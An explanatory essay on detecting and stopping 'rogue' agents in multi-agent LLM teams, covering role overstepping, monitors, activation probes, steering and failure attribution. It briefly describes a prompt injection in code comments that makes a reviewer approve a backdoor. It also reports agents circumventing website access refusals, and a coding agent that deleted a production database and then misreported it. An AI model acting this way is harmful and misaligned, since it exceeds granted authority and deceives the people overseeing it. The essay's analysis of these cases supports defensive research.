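# Rogue agents in teams of language-model agents: detecting them, and whether stopping them improves the team's work

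## Agent teams, assigned roles and what "rogue" means

An agent team, called a multi-agent system in the research literature, is a group of programs that exchange messages to complete one task. Each program, or *agent*, runs a large language model in a loop. On each pass, the model reads messages and the results of earlier actions, then writes a message or takes an action such as running code. Many teams divide the work by *role*, meaning the responsibilities, limits and permitted actions that a developer assigns to one agent, usually in its prompt.

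Because the agents build on each other's output, a single one can make the whole team fail. A *rogue agent* is one whose behaviour departs from its role in the team and threatens the task, whatever the cause. Researchers have tried to improve the team's work by detecting and stopping such agents while the team is still working. Whether this helps depends a good deal on what was wrong with the agent, and people use "rogue" for quite different problems.

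For example, a team of three agents might have to write a program for booking meeting rooms. A programmer writes the code, a reviewer reads it and comments, and a tester runs it and reports what breaks. In one run, the reviewer notices that a function mishandles overlapping bookings and rewrites the function instead of commenting on the problem.

### The parts of a team

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, describe a team formally. It has agents g₁, g₂ and so on, a shared task T, and a communication channel C that stores the messages they share. Each agent gᵢ has private knowledge Kᵢ and a set of permitted actions Aᵢ. In the booking team, the programmer might alone have the customer's notes, and only the tester might be able to run the program. On turn j an agent chooses the action a with probability

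P(Action = a | Kᵢ, Cⱼ, T),

which depends on what that agent alone has, on what the channel holds by then, and on the task. The formula makes it easy to see how trouble spreads. Whatever one agent writes becomes part of the channel for the others, so a false statement on turn 3 can shift the odds of every action from turn 4 onwards.

Whether an action is "permitted" can depend on the software around the agent, which may block the action, or on the prompt, which may only tell the agent not to take it. The reviewer in the example could rewrite the function because it had a tool for editing files and only a sentence in its prompt prohibited the change.

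Designs also differ in who acts when. In the detective games Barbi and colleagues built for their experiments, the agents take turns in a fixed rotation. Other teams have an *orchestrator*, a central agent that hands out the work and manages its execution. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) presents this design as the basic form of a multi-agent system. In the booking team, an orchestrator would pass the customer's request to the programmer and the finished code to the reviewer, and would decide when the tester had done enough.

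### Where role-based teams came from

Two systems from the summer of 2023 set the pattern for agent teams with assigned roles, and both appeared in conference proceedings in 2024. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits software development into design, coding and testing, and splits each phase into subtasks that two agents settle in conversation. An instructor gives directions, and an assistant answers with text or code until they agree. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase. According to *Think-on-Process* (2024), ChatDev has seven roles: three company executives, a programmer, a reviewer, a designer and a tester.

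*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) modelled a company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer. Each agent has a written goal, constraints and its own tools, such as web search for the product manager and code execution for the engineer. The team follows the standard operating procedures of human software firms, and its members pass each other documents in fixed formats, whereas ChatDev's agents chat. Each agent subscribes to the types of message relevant to its role and acts once it has received everything it depends on. MetaGPT and ChatDev both fix the team's organisation in advance. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), AutoGen, a framework from the same period, left the organisation to the developer.

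These designs used roles to reduce errors. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, which compound when one model's output feeds the next. Hong and colleagues wanted specialised agents to check intermediate results before other agents built on them, and to break a complex job into pieces small enough to get right. Qian and colleagues were also concerned about hallucinations, in their case code that was incomplete or would not run. They also wanted to keep each conversation short and on one subject, so that agents would not have to deal with too much of the project's history at once.

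Hong and colleagues reported that MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of those in MBPP at the first attempt, more than any earlier system they compared. Both are standard sets of small programming problems. Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev on software requests from their own collection. Their quality score multiplies measures of whether the code is complete, whether it runs and whether it matches the request. ChatDev scored 0.40, against 0.15 for MetaGPT and 0.14 for GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent. I hesitate to credit ChatDev's large lead to roles, because MetaGPT also has roles and scored only 0.01 higher than the single agent. The systems also differ in their prompts, conversation patterns and self-checks, and the people who built ChatDev also built the test.

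In 2023, Qian and colleagues observed that when two models simply talk to each other, they fall into "role flipping", in which the agent that should take instructions starts giving them. ChatDev's prompts spell out each agent's role, the rules of the conversation and the conditions for ending it, partly to prevent this.

### Confused, overstepping and compromised agents

For Barbi and colleagues, a rogue agent is a confused one. In one of their games, several agents each hold a few facts about a culprit and may share a fact, skip a turn or accuse a suspect. An accusation ends the game for everyone. An agent that accuses while its output probabilities are spread over several suspects breaks no rule, since accusing is permitted, but it ends the game before the others have shared all their facts. Their monitor uses that spread in probabilities as its signal. In the booking team, the counterpart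 is a reviewer that mistakes a correct function for a faulty one and reports it, which leads the programmer to change working code.

*Role overstepping*, by contrast, is when an agent does work that the role descriptions assign to another agent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define it almost the same way in *Mind Your Own Role* and apply the definition to an agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, actions and results. Their example is a code reviewer that edits the code, as in the booking team.

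Whether an act counts as overstepping depends on the role of the agent that does it. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) separates a "verifier", which only evaluates what other agents produce, from a "refiner", which changes it. The booking team's reviewer was given a verifier's job but acts as a refiner. In *CodeAgent* (2024), the reviewer's role description includes fixing bugs, so the same rewrite would be ordinary work. The definition also leaves a gap. If the reviewer deletes the whole project and no role description gives anyone that job, it has not overstepped, although it has certainly gone wrong.

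Yang and colleagues found that in ChatDev, running on a small model (Qwen-2.5-7B), tasks with overstepping had quality scores 20.75% lower than tasks without it and took 86.24% longer. Because the comparison is observational, it doesn't show how much of the loss overstepping caused. A hard request could both lead the reviewer to edit the code and lower the quality of the result.

A *compromised* agent is one whose instructions, memory or inputs an attacker has altered. Suppose the programmer copies code from the internet that includes a comment telling any reviewer to approve it. The reviewer reads the comment as an instruction and approves a function that gives the attacker hidden access.

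This last reviewer always stays in role, reading code and giving verdicts as instructed, so it would pass a check on role adherence. It might also pass a check on uncertainty, since an agent that follows a clear instruction isn't necessarily uncertain.

Staying in role can ruin a task without any attacker. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, a paper from 2026, contains a good case. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports a re-run of the original 2023 release of MetaGPT, in which each agent worked from the previous agent's document and not from the shared task environment. Files piled up where the architect's early design had put them, which was not where the task expected them. Every agent had done its job. (The old release was not built for that evaluation, so the case is better evidence about fixed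 pipelines than about MetaGPT's worth.)

An agent can also help its team by stepping out of its role. Qian and colleagues built a "role reversal" into ChatDev, in which the assistant questions the instructor before answering, for example about the exact name of a software library. They report that this reduces coding errors. The designers planned the reversal, so it is hardly disobedience, but it counts against the idea that a strict separation of roles is always best.

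The reviewer that rewrites the code may or may not be a rogue agent, depending on the run. If the programmer has no turns left and the new function handles overlapping bookings correctly, the reviewer has overstepped its role but saved the task. By the definition above, it is not rogue in that run, because it threatened nothing. But the customer's notes, which only the programmer has, may say that the director can double-book. In that case the rewrite removes a feature the reviewer could not have known about, and the reviewer is rogue.

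### "Rogue" in the press and in security lists

In 2026 "rogue" was also used for agents that exceed the authority people gave them over the outside world, whether or not they work in a team. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had admitted that their agents had "gone rogue" and tried to get into websites in ways beyond their remit. An OpenAI agent assigned to summarise public data on medical spending was refused access on the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and tried another way in. A whole team can also exceed its authority together, as in the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 agents took part. Chetan Arora of Monash University told the newspaper that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations never write that boundary down. The same problem arises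 in a team when a reviewer's prompt does not say whether it may edit, because a monitor then has no written rule to check its edits against.

Bernard Montel, a field chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, objects to the word "rogue" itself. He argues in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026) that models have no malice or free will and pursue the objectives people set for them, often by a shortcut the developers failed to foresee. He thinks the label gives companies a scapegoat and draws attention away from strict permissions and isolated test environments. Montel works for a security vendor and prefers the security industry's own remedies, but his point also applies to teams. For example, someone gave the booking team's reviewer a file-editing tool it did not need. Calling the reviewer rogue identifies where in the record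 the departure happened, but leaves open whether the model, the prompt or the permissions are to blame.

The security field has its own definitions, which have changed over time. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose lists of common software risks many companies follow. In its catalogue of threats to agents, OWASP defines "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems" (entry T13) as malicious or compromised agents that operate outside normal monitoring and take unauthorised actions or leak data. It has separate entries for misaligned and deceptive behaviour without an attacker (T7) and for falsehoods that spread (T5). Its example of T5 is an agent that misreads a suspicious payment as legitimate, while later agents rely on its judgement.

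OWASP's later list of ten top risks is broader. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its last entry, ASI10 "Rogue Agents", in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work, adds behavioural drift to the possible causes. His example is a coding agent from Replit that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes rogue agents more briefly as agents that drift or are compromised and then cause harm beyond their intended scope.

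In the booking team, T13 covers only the reviewer that obeyed the planted comment. ASI10 also covers that reviewer, and would cover the rewriting reviewer if the rewrite did harm. Neither covers the reviewer that honestly misread a correct function, the case closest to what Barbi and colleagues study. "Rogue" can therefore refer to different agents in the security literature and in research on team performance. The categories also overlap in use. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of real incidents and research demonstrations, 350 of the 451 records within OWASP's scope have more than one of the ten codes.

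### Faults, alarms and activations

Engineers who study how systems break distinguish three stages. A *fault* is the underlying cause: for example, the programmer's prompt does not specify whether a booking that ends at 10:00 overlaps one that starts at 10:00. An *error* is the wrong state this produces inside the system, such as a function in the shared code that rejects back-to-back bookings. A *failure* occurs when the delivered result is wrong and the customer cannot book the room. A fault can lie dormant for many runs, and a tester can catch an error before it becomes a failure, which makes intervention possible. Papers on agents often use these terms more loosely. Barbi and colleagues refer to predicting a "future error" in their abstract and predicting task failure in the body of the paper, but mean the same thing.

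Stepping in requires a *monitor*, a program or model that scores agents during a run. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, also called a *trigger*. Suppose a monitor watches 100 runs of the booking team, and the reviewer rewrites code in 20 of them. The monitor raises an alarm in 25 runs, and the reviewer had rewritten code in 15 of those.

- *Precision* is the share of alarms that were right: 15 of 25, or 60%.
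- *Recall* is the share of real cases that set off an alarm: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.67. It punishes imbalance: a monitor with perfect precision and 10% recall gets only 0.18.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless runs that set off an alarm anyway: 10 of 80, or 12.5%. Each of these alarms is a *false trigger*.

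Precision depends heavily on how common the misbehavior is. If the reviewer rewrote code in only 20 of 1,000 runs, the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would raise 15 correct alarms and about 122 false ones, and its precision would drop to 11%. Precision measured on a test set full of misbehaving agents can therefore overstate how precise a monitor will be among mostly well-behaved ones. In the paper by Barbi and colleagues, "precision" also means the share of correct accusations among the games in which an agent accused someone, which measures the players rather than the monitor.

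Some monitors read an agent's text, while others read its *activations*, the internal numerical states of the model as it reads or writes. Each layer of the model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers that depend on the context. For example, adding the line "comment on the code, do not edit it" to the prompt of the booking team's reviewer changes the numbers at the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a role instruction and found that the instruction moved the activations in a consistent direction. Activations from overstepping and role-adherent trajectories also formed visibly different clusters, at least for the chief-executive role and the layers they plotted. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations, can estimate the probability that the agent is overstepping. It needs access to the inside of the model, which users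 of closed models over the internet usually do not have.

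## Measuring and enforcing an agent's role

Before anyone can measure whether an agent departs from its role, the developer has to write down what each agent must do, what it must not do and when it should pass the work on. A prompt such as "You are a careful code reviewer" doesn't specify most of this.

### Writing a checkable role

For the booking team's reviewer, such a role might read:

- Duty: give every function a verdict of "accept" or "change", and for each "change" cite the line and the customer's requirement.
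- Forbidden: writing to any file in the code folder, or posting replacement code in a message.
- Handover: send the work to the tester once every function has an "accept", and otherwise return it to the programmer. After three rounds, stop and ask a person.

The forbidden actions are the easiest part of a role to check, because the software around the agents can often block them. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of agents whose roles are enforced this way. The planner can read the full requirements but cannot edit files or run commands. The executor edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief. The verifier can read the requirements and the executor's files and logs, and only it can write the final sign-off. Each agent works in its own container, an isolated environment with its own file permissions. No single agent can read the requirements, change the code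 and approve the result, so the planner has to pass on the details the executor needs.

A developer can copy the format, which is a table with one row per folder or tool, one column per agent, and "read", "write" or nothing in each cell. If the reviewer's cell for the code folder contains "read", any attempt by the reviewer to write there is a clear violation. But permissions only cover actions taken through a tool. The reviewer can still paste a rewritten function into its comments, and only its role description prohibits that.

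Some instructions also matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) discusses an agent that does simple arithmetic in its reply even though the prompt requires a calculator tool. If the answer is right, the violation may even save time. The paper recommends that developers separate mandatory constraints from optional guidance. For the reviewer, "do not edit files" could be mandatory and "start with the most serious problem" optional. A monitor that treats both alike will raise many alarms that need no action.

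*Multi-Agent Systems Need Handoff Contracts, Not Just Role Prompts* (2026), a blog post, gives a useful list of what a handover should specify: the required inputs, the owner of the next action, the conditions for success and failure, a deadline, and rules about what an agent may write to shared memory or outside systems. Without these, an agent may retry after a timeout when nobody knows whether its first attempt changed anything. The booking team's tester, for example, could reserve the same room twice.

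A handover condition can also distort comparisons between teams and single agents. By default, TeamBench fails a run if the sign-off file is missing, and single agents often never write it. *Global Coherence* (2026), a reanalysis of TeamBench's published runs, gives pass rates of 35.4% for teams and 15.9% for fully informed single agents under that rule. Counting runs that failed only on the sign-off as passes changes the rates to 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference is no longer significant. Kim and colleagues use the lenient count for their leaderboard.

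An agent's duties are the hardest part of its role to check, because an agent that weighed the evidence can write the same verdict as one that only counted votes. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what an agent receives and observing whether its decision changes. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. In one scenario, two agents act as chairs of a scientific conference and decide whether to accept a paper. They can read the paper, the authors' reply and four reviews. Three generic reviews argue against the real conference's decision, and the fourth uses details from the paper to argue for it.

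The chairs sided with the generic majority in 48% of decisions when the prompt gave only a role title and a task, and in 28% when it also listed their duties, such as overriding a recommendation that merely tallies votes. The remaining 28% may reflect the models' own judgment of the papers rather than neglect of their duties, because it was no higher than expected from the decisions the models made when Xie and colleagues gave them the paper alone. Listing the duties also reduced how often the chairs followed a detailed majority that agreed with the real decision, from 99% of cases to 91%.

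The same method works for a small team. A developer can plant a bug in the booking program and see whether the reviewer reports it. That is a better test of whether the reviewer is doing its job than how thorough its comments sound.

### Using a model as judge

Researchers often measure overstepping by using another model to classify an agent's behavior. Yang and colleagues give GPT-4o the descriptions of all the roles, the current agent's role and its trajectory, and GPT-4o labels the trajectory as role-adherent or role-overstepping. They instruct it to ignore the quality of the work and to flag an agent only for doing another agent's job, not for discussing that job or suggesting changes. In the booking team, an agent could comment that "this comparison should include the end time" but would be flagged for rewriting another agent's function. A single instance is enough to flag the whole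 trajectory.

The researchers hand-labelled a sample of ChatDev trajectories, half of which GPT-4o had flagged. Their labels matched GPT-4o's in 96% of cases for the code reviewer, 98% for the chief product officer and 100% for the chief executive. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample came from one framework running on one model.

Models are much less reliable when they judge whether the work is correct. Kim and colleagues asked three models whether each of 285 runs had passed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.74 when the prompt included the automatic grader's verdict and only 0.07 when it did not. A judge often cannot tell from the text whether code works, though it can usually tell whether a reviewer wrote any.

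Calling a model after every message is expensive, so *Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a model judge with simple rules. Each agent states its role, what it will deliver this turn and what it needs from others. The rules check that these statements are present, look for words that do not fit the role and check the dependencies between agents. The model judges only the cases that the rules leave in doubt. The rules alone reached an average F1 of 0.64, the model alone 0.77 and the combination 0.85.

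In the paper, "role drift" includes duplicated work, contradictory decisions and unproductive debates as well as overstepping. Two human annotators agreed on the labels at 0.78 on the same kind of scale, so even people with a codebook label some cases differently.

Overstepping is common in small models, but only in certain roles. Yang and colleagues ran ChatDev on 2,000 programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The chief executive overstepped in 35.7% of tasks, the chief product officer in 31.9% and the code reviewer in 18.5%. The programmer, the chief technology officer and the tester each did so in under 1.5%. In MetaGPT, the product manager and the project manager accounted for most of the overstepping. An agent that plans or comments can easily slip into writing code, which is already the programmer's job. Model size also matters. In a separate comparison,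 overstepping occurred in 35.8% of tasks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 55.9% with a 2.5-billion-parameter one.

### The role clarity score

A judge's yes or no is awkward to use in training, which works best with a quantity that changes smoothly. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, therefore define a score based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. (*Diagnose, Localize, Align* proposes another measure, a role adherence score for each query, on the grounds that overall pass rates hide individual violations.)

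Let bᵢ be the embedding of what agent i wrote during a run, and rⱼ the embedding of agent j's role description. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compare each agent's behaviour with every role description by cosine similarity, sᵢⱼ = cos(bᵢ, rⱼ). It is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
2. Turn each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax: pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the shares favour the largest similarity.
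3. Arrange the shares in a matrix P, with one row per agent, and subtract the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: M = P − I. If every agent resembled only its own role, P would equal I and M would contain only zeros.
4. Square all the entries of M, add them up and take the square root. The result is the Frobenius norm, F.
5. Compute the score, 1 ÷ (1 + F). A perfect team scores 1.

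Suppose the booking team's programmer has a similarity of 0.8 to its own description and 0.6 to the reviewer's. The reviewer, which has been rewriting code, has a similarity of 0.7 to the programmer's description and 0.5 to its own. With a temperature of 0.1, the softmax turns both rows into (0.88, 0.12), so the reviewer looks exactly like the programmer. After subtracting the identity matrix, the programmer's row is (−0.12, 0.12) and the reviewer's is (0.88, −0.88). The squares add up to 1.58, so F is 1.26 and the score is about 0.44.

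With a temperature of 1, the same similarities give two rows of (0.55, 0.45). F drops to about 1.00 and the score rises to 0.50, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. The choice matters even more when comparing teams. If the reviewer had kept to its role, its similarities might have been 0.5 to the programmer's description and 0.7 to its own:

| | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
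| Reviewer behaves like the programmer | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Reviewer keeps to its role | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The two teams' scores differ clearly at the lower temperature but barely at the higher one. Zhou and colleagues list their other training settings but not the temperature, which makes their scores hard to interpret. The number of agents also affects the score. If every agent's behaviour resembles all the descriptions equally, a team of two scores 0.50 and a team of seven scores 0.29.

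Yang and colleagues also report a "role clarity score", but they calculate it as the cosine similarity between an agent's trajectory and its own role description, without comparing the trajectory with the other roles. The two papers' scores are therefore not on the same scale.

### Four ways to enforce a role

Agents in ChatDev do much of their work in messages, where file permissions are of little use. Yang and colleagues compared four methods that change what the agents write, and applied them only to roles whose agents often overstepped.

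The simplest way to enforce an agent's role is to put examples in its prompt. Each agent gets a reminder to stay in its role, along with one example of an agent doing so and one of an agent overstepping, both from other tasks. This needs no training and works with closed models.

Another method is to judge each response and regenerate it if necessary. GPT-4o checks whether the agent has overstepped its role and, if so, summarises the problem. The agent then tries again, using its old response and the summary. This adapts an idea from Wang and colleagues. The third time an agent drifts, their system also returns to the last good state and gives the subtask to an agent whose role fits it.

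Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Zhou and colleagues ran ChatDev many times and kept only the runs in which both the chief executive and the chief product officer stayed in role and followed the required format. They then trained the two agents on these runs with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The training minimised

L = L(text) + λ · L(role), where L(role) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢᵢ.

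L(text) is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next word in the kept runs. L(role) penalises an agent whose behaviour resembles other roles more than its own. It uses the shares from the role clarity score, and λ sets the weight of L(role).

The role term greatly raised the role clarity score but did little to reduce overstepping. With Qwen, the final overstepping rate was 8.4% with the term and 10.6% without it, while the final scores were 0.91 and 0.52. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.2% and 0.0%, and the scores were 0.85 and 0.53. This probably happened because the model being trained also computes the embeddings of its own behaviour, so training can raise the score by changing how the model represents its text, even if the text stays much the same. A high role clarity score is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in a model trained on that score.

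Steering leaves the model's parameters alone and changes its activations as it writes. Yang and colleagues take the shift in activations that a role instruction causes at one chosen layer and average it over many subtasks, which gives the role's steering vector v. They also train a probe to estimate the probability p of overstepping from the current activation h. For each new word or word fragment, they replace h with

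h′ = h + α · p · v.

The constant α sets the overall strength of the steering and was set to 1.2 for Qwen. When the probe gives a probability of 0.9, the method adds 1.08 times the steering vector, which pushes the model strongly towards the behaviour that the role instruction produces. At a probability of 0.05, it adds 0.06 times the vector, which has little effect. In one example with a code reviewer, the probability began to rise before the reviewer had written any code, so steering could act before the violation. Preparing the vector and the probe took about a ninth of the computation that fine-tuning did.

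### What enforcement did for the team's work

Zhou and colleagues report a large fall in overstepping and a smaller improvement in the team's work. With Qwen, the overstepping rate fell from 46.4% to 8.4%, and what they call the task success rate rose from 0.677 to 0.691. With Llama, overstepping fell from 43.4% to 0.2% and success rose from 0.617 to 0.676.

These overstepping rates come from SWE-Dev, where agents add features to existing code, but the success rates come from the 1,200 software requests that ChatDev's creators collected. On those requests, overstepping fell from 81.3% to 15.5% with Qwen and from 62.3% to zero with Llama. Qwen's gain of 0.014 therefore accompanied an even larger fall in overstepping than the one on SWE-Dev.

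The overstepping rate depends partly on formatting. Zhou and colleagues measure it using a marker that ChatDev's agents write when they reach a decision. For the untrained Qwen team on SWE-Dev, the rate was 46.4% by one formatting criterion and 67.0% by another. After training, the rates were 8.4% and 9.0%. Training may have lowered the rates partly by teaching the agents to write the marker correctly.

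TheName "task success" also overstates what was measured. It averages the three automatic measures in ChatDev's quality score: the share of programs without placeholders, the share that run, and the similarity between the embeddings of the code and the request. None tests whether the software does what the customer asked, so a booking program that rejects every back-to-back meeting could still score well. With Qwen, the share of programs that ran fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.6%.

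The size of the gain also depends on how the measures are combined. ChatDev's creators multiplied them, while Zhou and colleagues averaged them and got relative gains of about 2% for Qwen and 10% for Llama. Multiplying Zhou and colleagues' published averages for the measures instead gives gains of about 11% and 39%.

Yang and colleagues found larger and more consistent improvements on the same 1,200 requests. In ChatDev with Qwen, steering cut the number of overstepping trajectories by 86.6%, from 987 to 132. In MetaGPT with Llama, the number fell by 73%, from 423 to 114. The table gives each method's average quality score, with the number of tokens (words and word fragments the models process), in thousands, in brackets.

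| Method | ChatDev, Qwen | ChatDev, Llama | MetaGPT, Qwen | MetaGPT, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original role prompts | 0.755 (37.7) | 0.745 (39.2) | 0.666 (43.6) | 0.685 (47.8) |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.813 (31.9) | 0.772 (34.6) | 0.692 (41.7) | 0.724 (42.4) |
| Judge and regenerate | 0.811 (51.3) | 0.807 (57.0) | 0.693 (59.4) | 0.745 (54.2) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.830 (26.1) | 0.804 (30.8) | 0.727 (38.1) | 0.722 (37.9) |
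| Steering | 0.838 (24.3) | 0.820 (26.5) | 0.734 (31.9) | 0.761 (29.3) |

Steering scored highest on quality in all four settings. It improved on the original prompts by 10.0% to 11.1%, used 27% to 39% fewer tokens and finished tasks at least 1.5 times as fast. Its lead over fine-tuning was under 0.01 in both Qwen settings, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so I would not conclude that steering is better than fine-tuning there.

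The examples in the prompt did well for such a simple method, achieving 37% to 69% of steering's quality gain while also saving tokens. Judging and regenerating improved quality too, but it used 13% to 45% more tokens than the original prompts, and all four teams took longer. GPT-4o both decided when to regenerate and counted overstepping afterwards, which probably makes this method's overstepping rate look lower than it is.

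The two papers report different gains from fine-tuning. With ChatDev and Qwen, Zhou and colleagues obtained a quality gain of 2.1%, while Yang and colleagues obtained 9.9% with a method modelled on theirs. Some of the difference may be because Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the code reviewer, which works directly on the program. But even before training, on the same requests with the same model, one paper reports overstepping in 42.7% of tasks and the other in 81.3%, so they evidently measure it somewhat differently.

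### Whether overstepping causes the loss

The enforcement experiments are better evidence of causation than the 20.75% quality gap between tasks with and without overstepping. Teams with and without enforcement get the same requests, so task difficulty cannot explain the difference between them. The experiments show that the methods improved the quality score, but not that they did so by reducing overstepping, because each method also changes other things. GPT-4o's feedback gives the team help from a stronger model. Fine-tuning trains the agents on runs that went smoothly. The steering vector reflects the whole role instruction, so it may push an agent to perform its duties as well as to stay within its limits.

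In Yang and colleagues' tests, less overstepping did not consistently mean better work, which suggests that overstepping is not the main cause of poor work. In ChatDev with Qwen, steering at a fixed strength without a probe reduced overstepping to 5.9% of tasks, compared with 7.8% for steering with the probe, but quality was lower (0.821 versus 0.838). The researchers occasionally saw meaningless output when they steered agents that were already in role. In the same setting, agents overstepped in 25.9% of tasks with examples in the prompt and 15.3% with regeneration, yet quality scores for the two methods were practically equal.

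A rough calculation supports this. If the whole 20.75% gap were causal and applied to these requests, eliminating overstepping would have raised the ChatDev team's quality from 0.755 to about 0.83. Steering raised it to 0.838 while some overstepping remained, so it probably helped in other ways. Under the same assumption, the quality of Zhou and colleagues' Qwen team would have risen from 0.677 to about 0.79, far above the 0.691 they observed.

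A cleaner test would run each request many times and compare that request's runs with and without overstepping, which removes differences in difficulty between requests. Steering with a random vector the same size as the role vector would show whether the role direction matters. Neither paper reports either test. Their main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a single collection of software requests, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

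Wang and colleagues tested their system with GPT-4, a larger but older model, on 150 software and research tasks. Drifting turns fell from 18.7 to 6.1 per task, and the success rate rose from 52.3% to 76.1%. Requiring the agents to declare their roles and commitments raised the success rate to 61.8%. Adding detection without automatic repair raised it to 68.5%, which is odd, because detection alone should not improve the work. The full system also lets agents retry after a mistake, and the baseline teams might have done better too with the same number of attempts.

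The most careful comparison on newer models found no improvement from enforcing roles with permissions. Kim and colleagues planned the comparison before collecting the data, using 25 tasks and models from three families, including Gemini-3 Flash. Teams whose roles were only described in their prompts passed 42.7% of runs, and teams with enforced roles passed 40.5%. The difference was not significant, though with about 150 runs per condition the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

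Enforcement reduced the verifier's attempts to edit the executor's code from 256 to 72. However, the executor did the planning more often, in 416 cases compared with 261, perhaps because it could no longer see the full requirements. The average share of turns that broke a role barely changed, from 6.4% without enforcement to 6.2% with it. The enforced teams had also lost their shared message history, which could have cancelled out a benefit from the permissions. The researchers tried to separate the two effects with a third group that had both permissions and a shared history, but technical failures removed about a third of its runs and left the result inconclusive.

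## Tracing a failed run to an agent and a step

To find out why a particular run failed, someone has to read its trajectory, since averages over many runs don't include that detail. The reader works out which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and at which step. Researchers call this *failure attribution*.

### Reading the log

Suppose the booking team delivers a program that rejects back-to-back meetings, although the tester reported that every test passed. At step 3, the programmer wrote in the shared plan that a meeting occupies its room up to and including the minute it ends, contradicting the customer's notes. It wrote code to match at step 5. The reviewer checked the code against the plan at step 8 and accepted it, and the tester based its tests on the same plan at step 11. The tester is the easiest agent to blame, because it handled the program last and approved it.

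To check that impression, a developer needs a record of every message, action and result, including errors from the software around the agents. Naagarajan and Streif point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) that many collections of failed runs omit parts of this record, and that attribution methods can perform differently when given all of it.

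The developer then looks for the first step where the agents departed from what they should have done and traces its effects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking which state changed and which later components used it. Here the state is one sentence in the plan. The code, review and tests all depend on that sentence, so "poor testing" would summarize the failure without explaining it.

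Finally, the developer asks which single correction would have changed the outcome. Correcting the plan at step 3 would probably have been enough. A test for back-to-back meetings at step 11 could also have saved the run, if the programmer had turns left to fix the code. When several corrections would have worked, the developer by convention chooses the earliest.

### The decisive step

The *decisive step* of a failed run is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state this as a procedure. Keep everything before step t as it was, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the team continue from there. Let Z(t) be 1 if the new run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The decisive step is then

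t* = min { t : Z(t) = 1 },

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. The replacement has to correct a mistake. If any action were allowed, an agent could simply write the finished answer at step 1, and step 1 would be decisive in every run.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses a short trajectory that illustrates the definition. A team had to count the lattice physics articles that appeared on a preprint site in January 2020 and were available in PostScript ("ps"), an older document format.

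- Step 0: an agent restates the manager's plan and passes on an earlier result of zero.
- Step 1: a script searches for the articles and counts those whose identifier contains the letters "ps". The identifier is a web address, which does not show the available formats.
- Step 2: the terminal runs the script and returns 0.
- Step 3: an agent accepts the zero and ends the run.

Step 2 contains no error, because the terminal ran the script as written. Correcting step 3 could have rescued the run if the agent had questioned the zero and the team had then found a sound way to count. A sound script at step 1 would have made that correction unnecessary, and step 1 comes earlier, so it is the best candidate for the decisive step. The zero inherited at step 0 made the wrong answer look confirmed, but deleting it would not have fixed the script.

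This is a judgement from reading the log, and confirming it would take a re-run with a better script. One re-run would not be enough, because language models choose their words partly at random and because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, the outside world may change between attempts. The corrected team might succeed in six attempts out of ten, and the original team in two out of ten when retried from the same point. The definition treats success as a yes or no, but a developer can run both versions several times and compare how often they succeed.

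Some failures have no decisive step under a stricter definition. Naagarajan and Streif studied single customer-service agents that change bookings and orders in a database. They replayed failed runs to find the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal. The booking team's run would also have no decisive step under this definition, because the team could have corrected the plan at any point before delivery.

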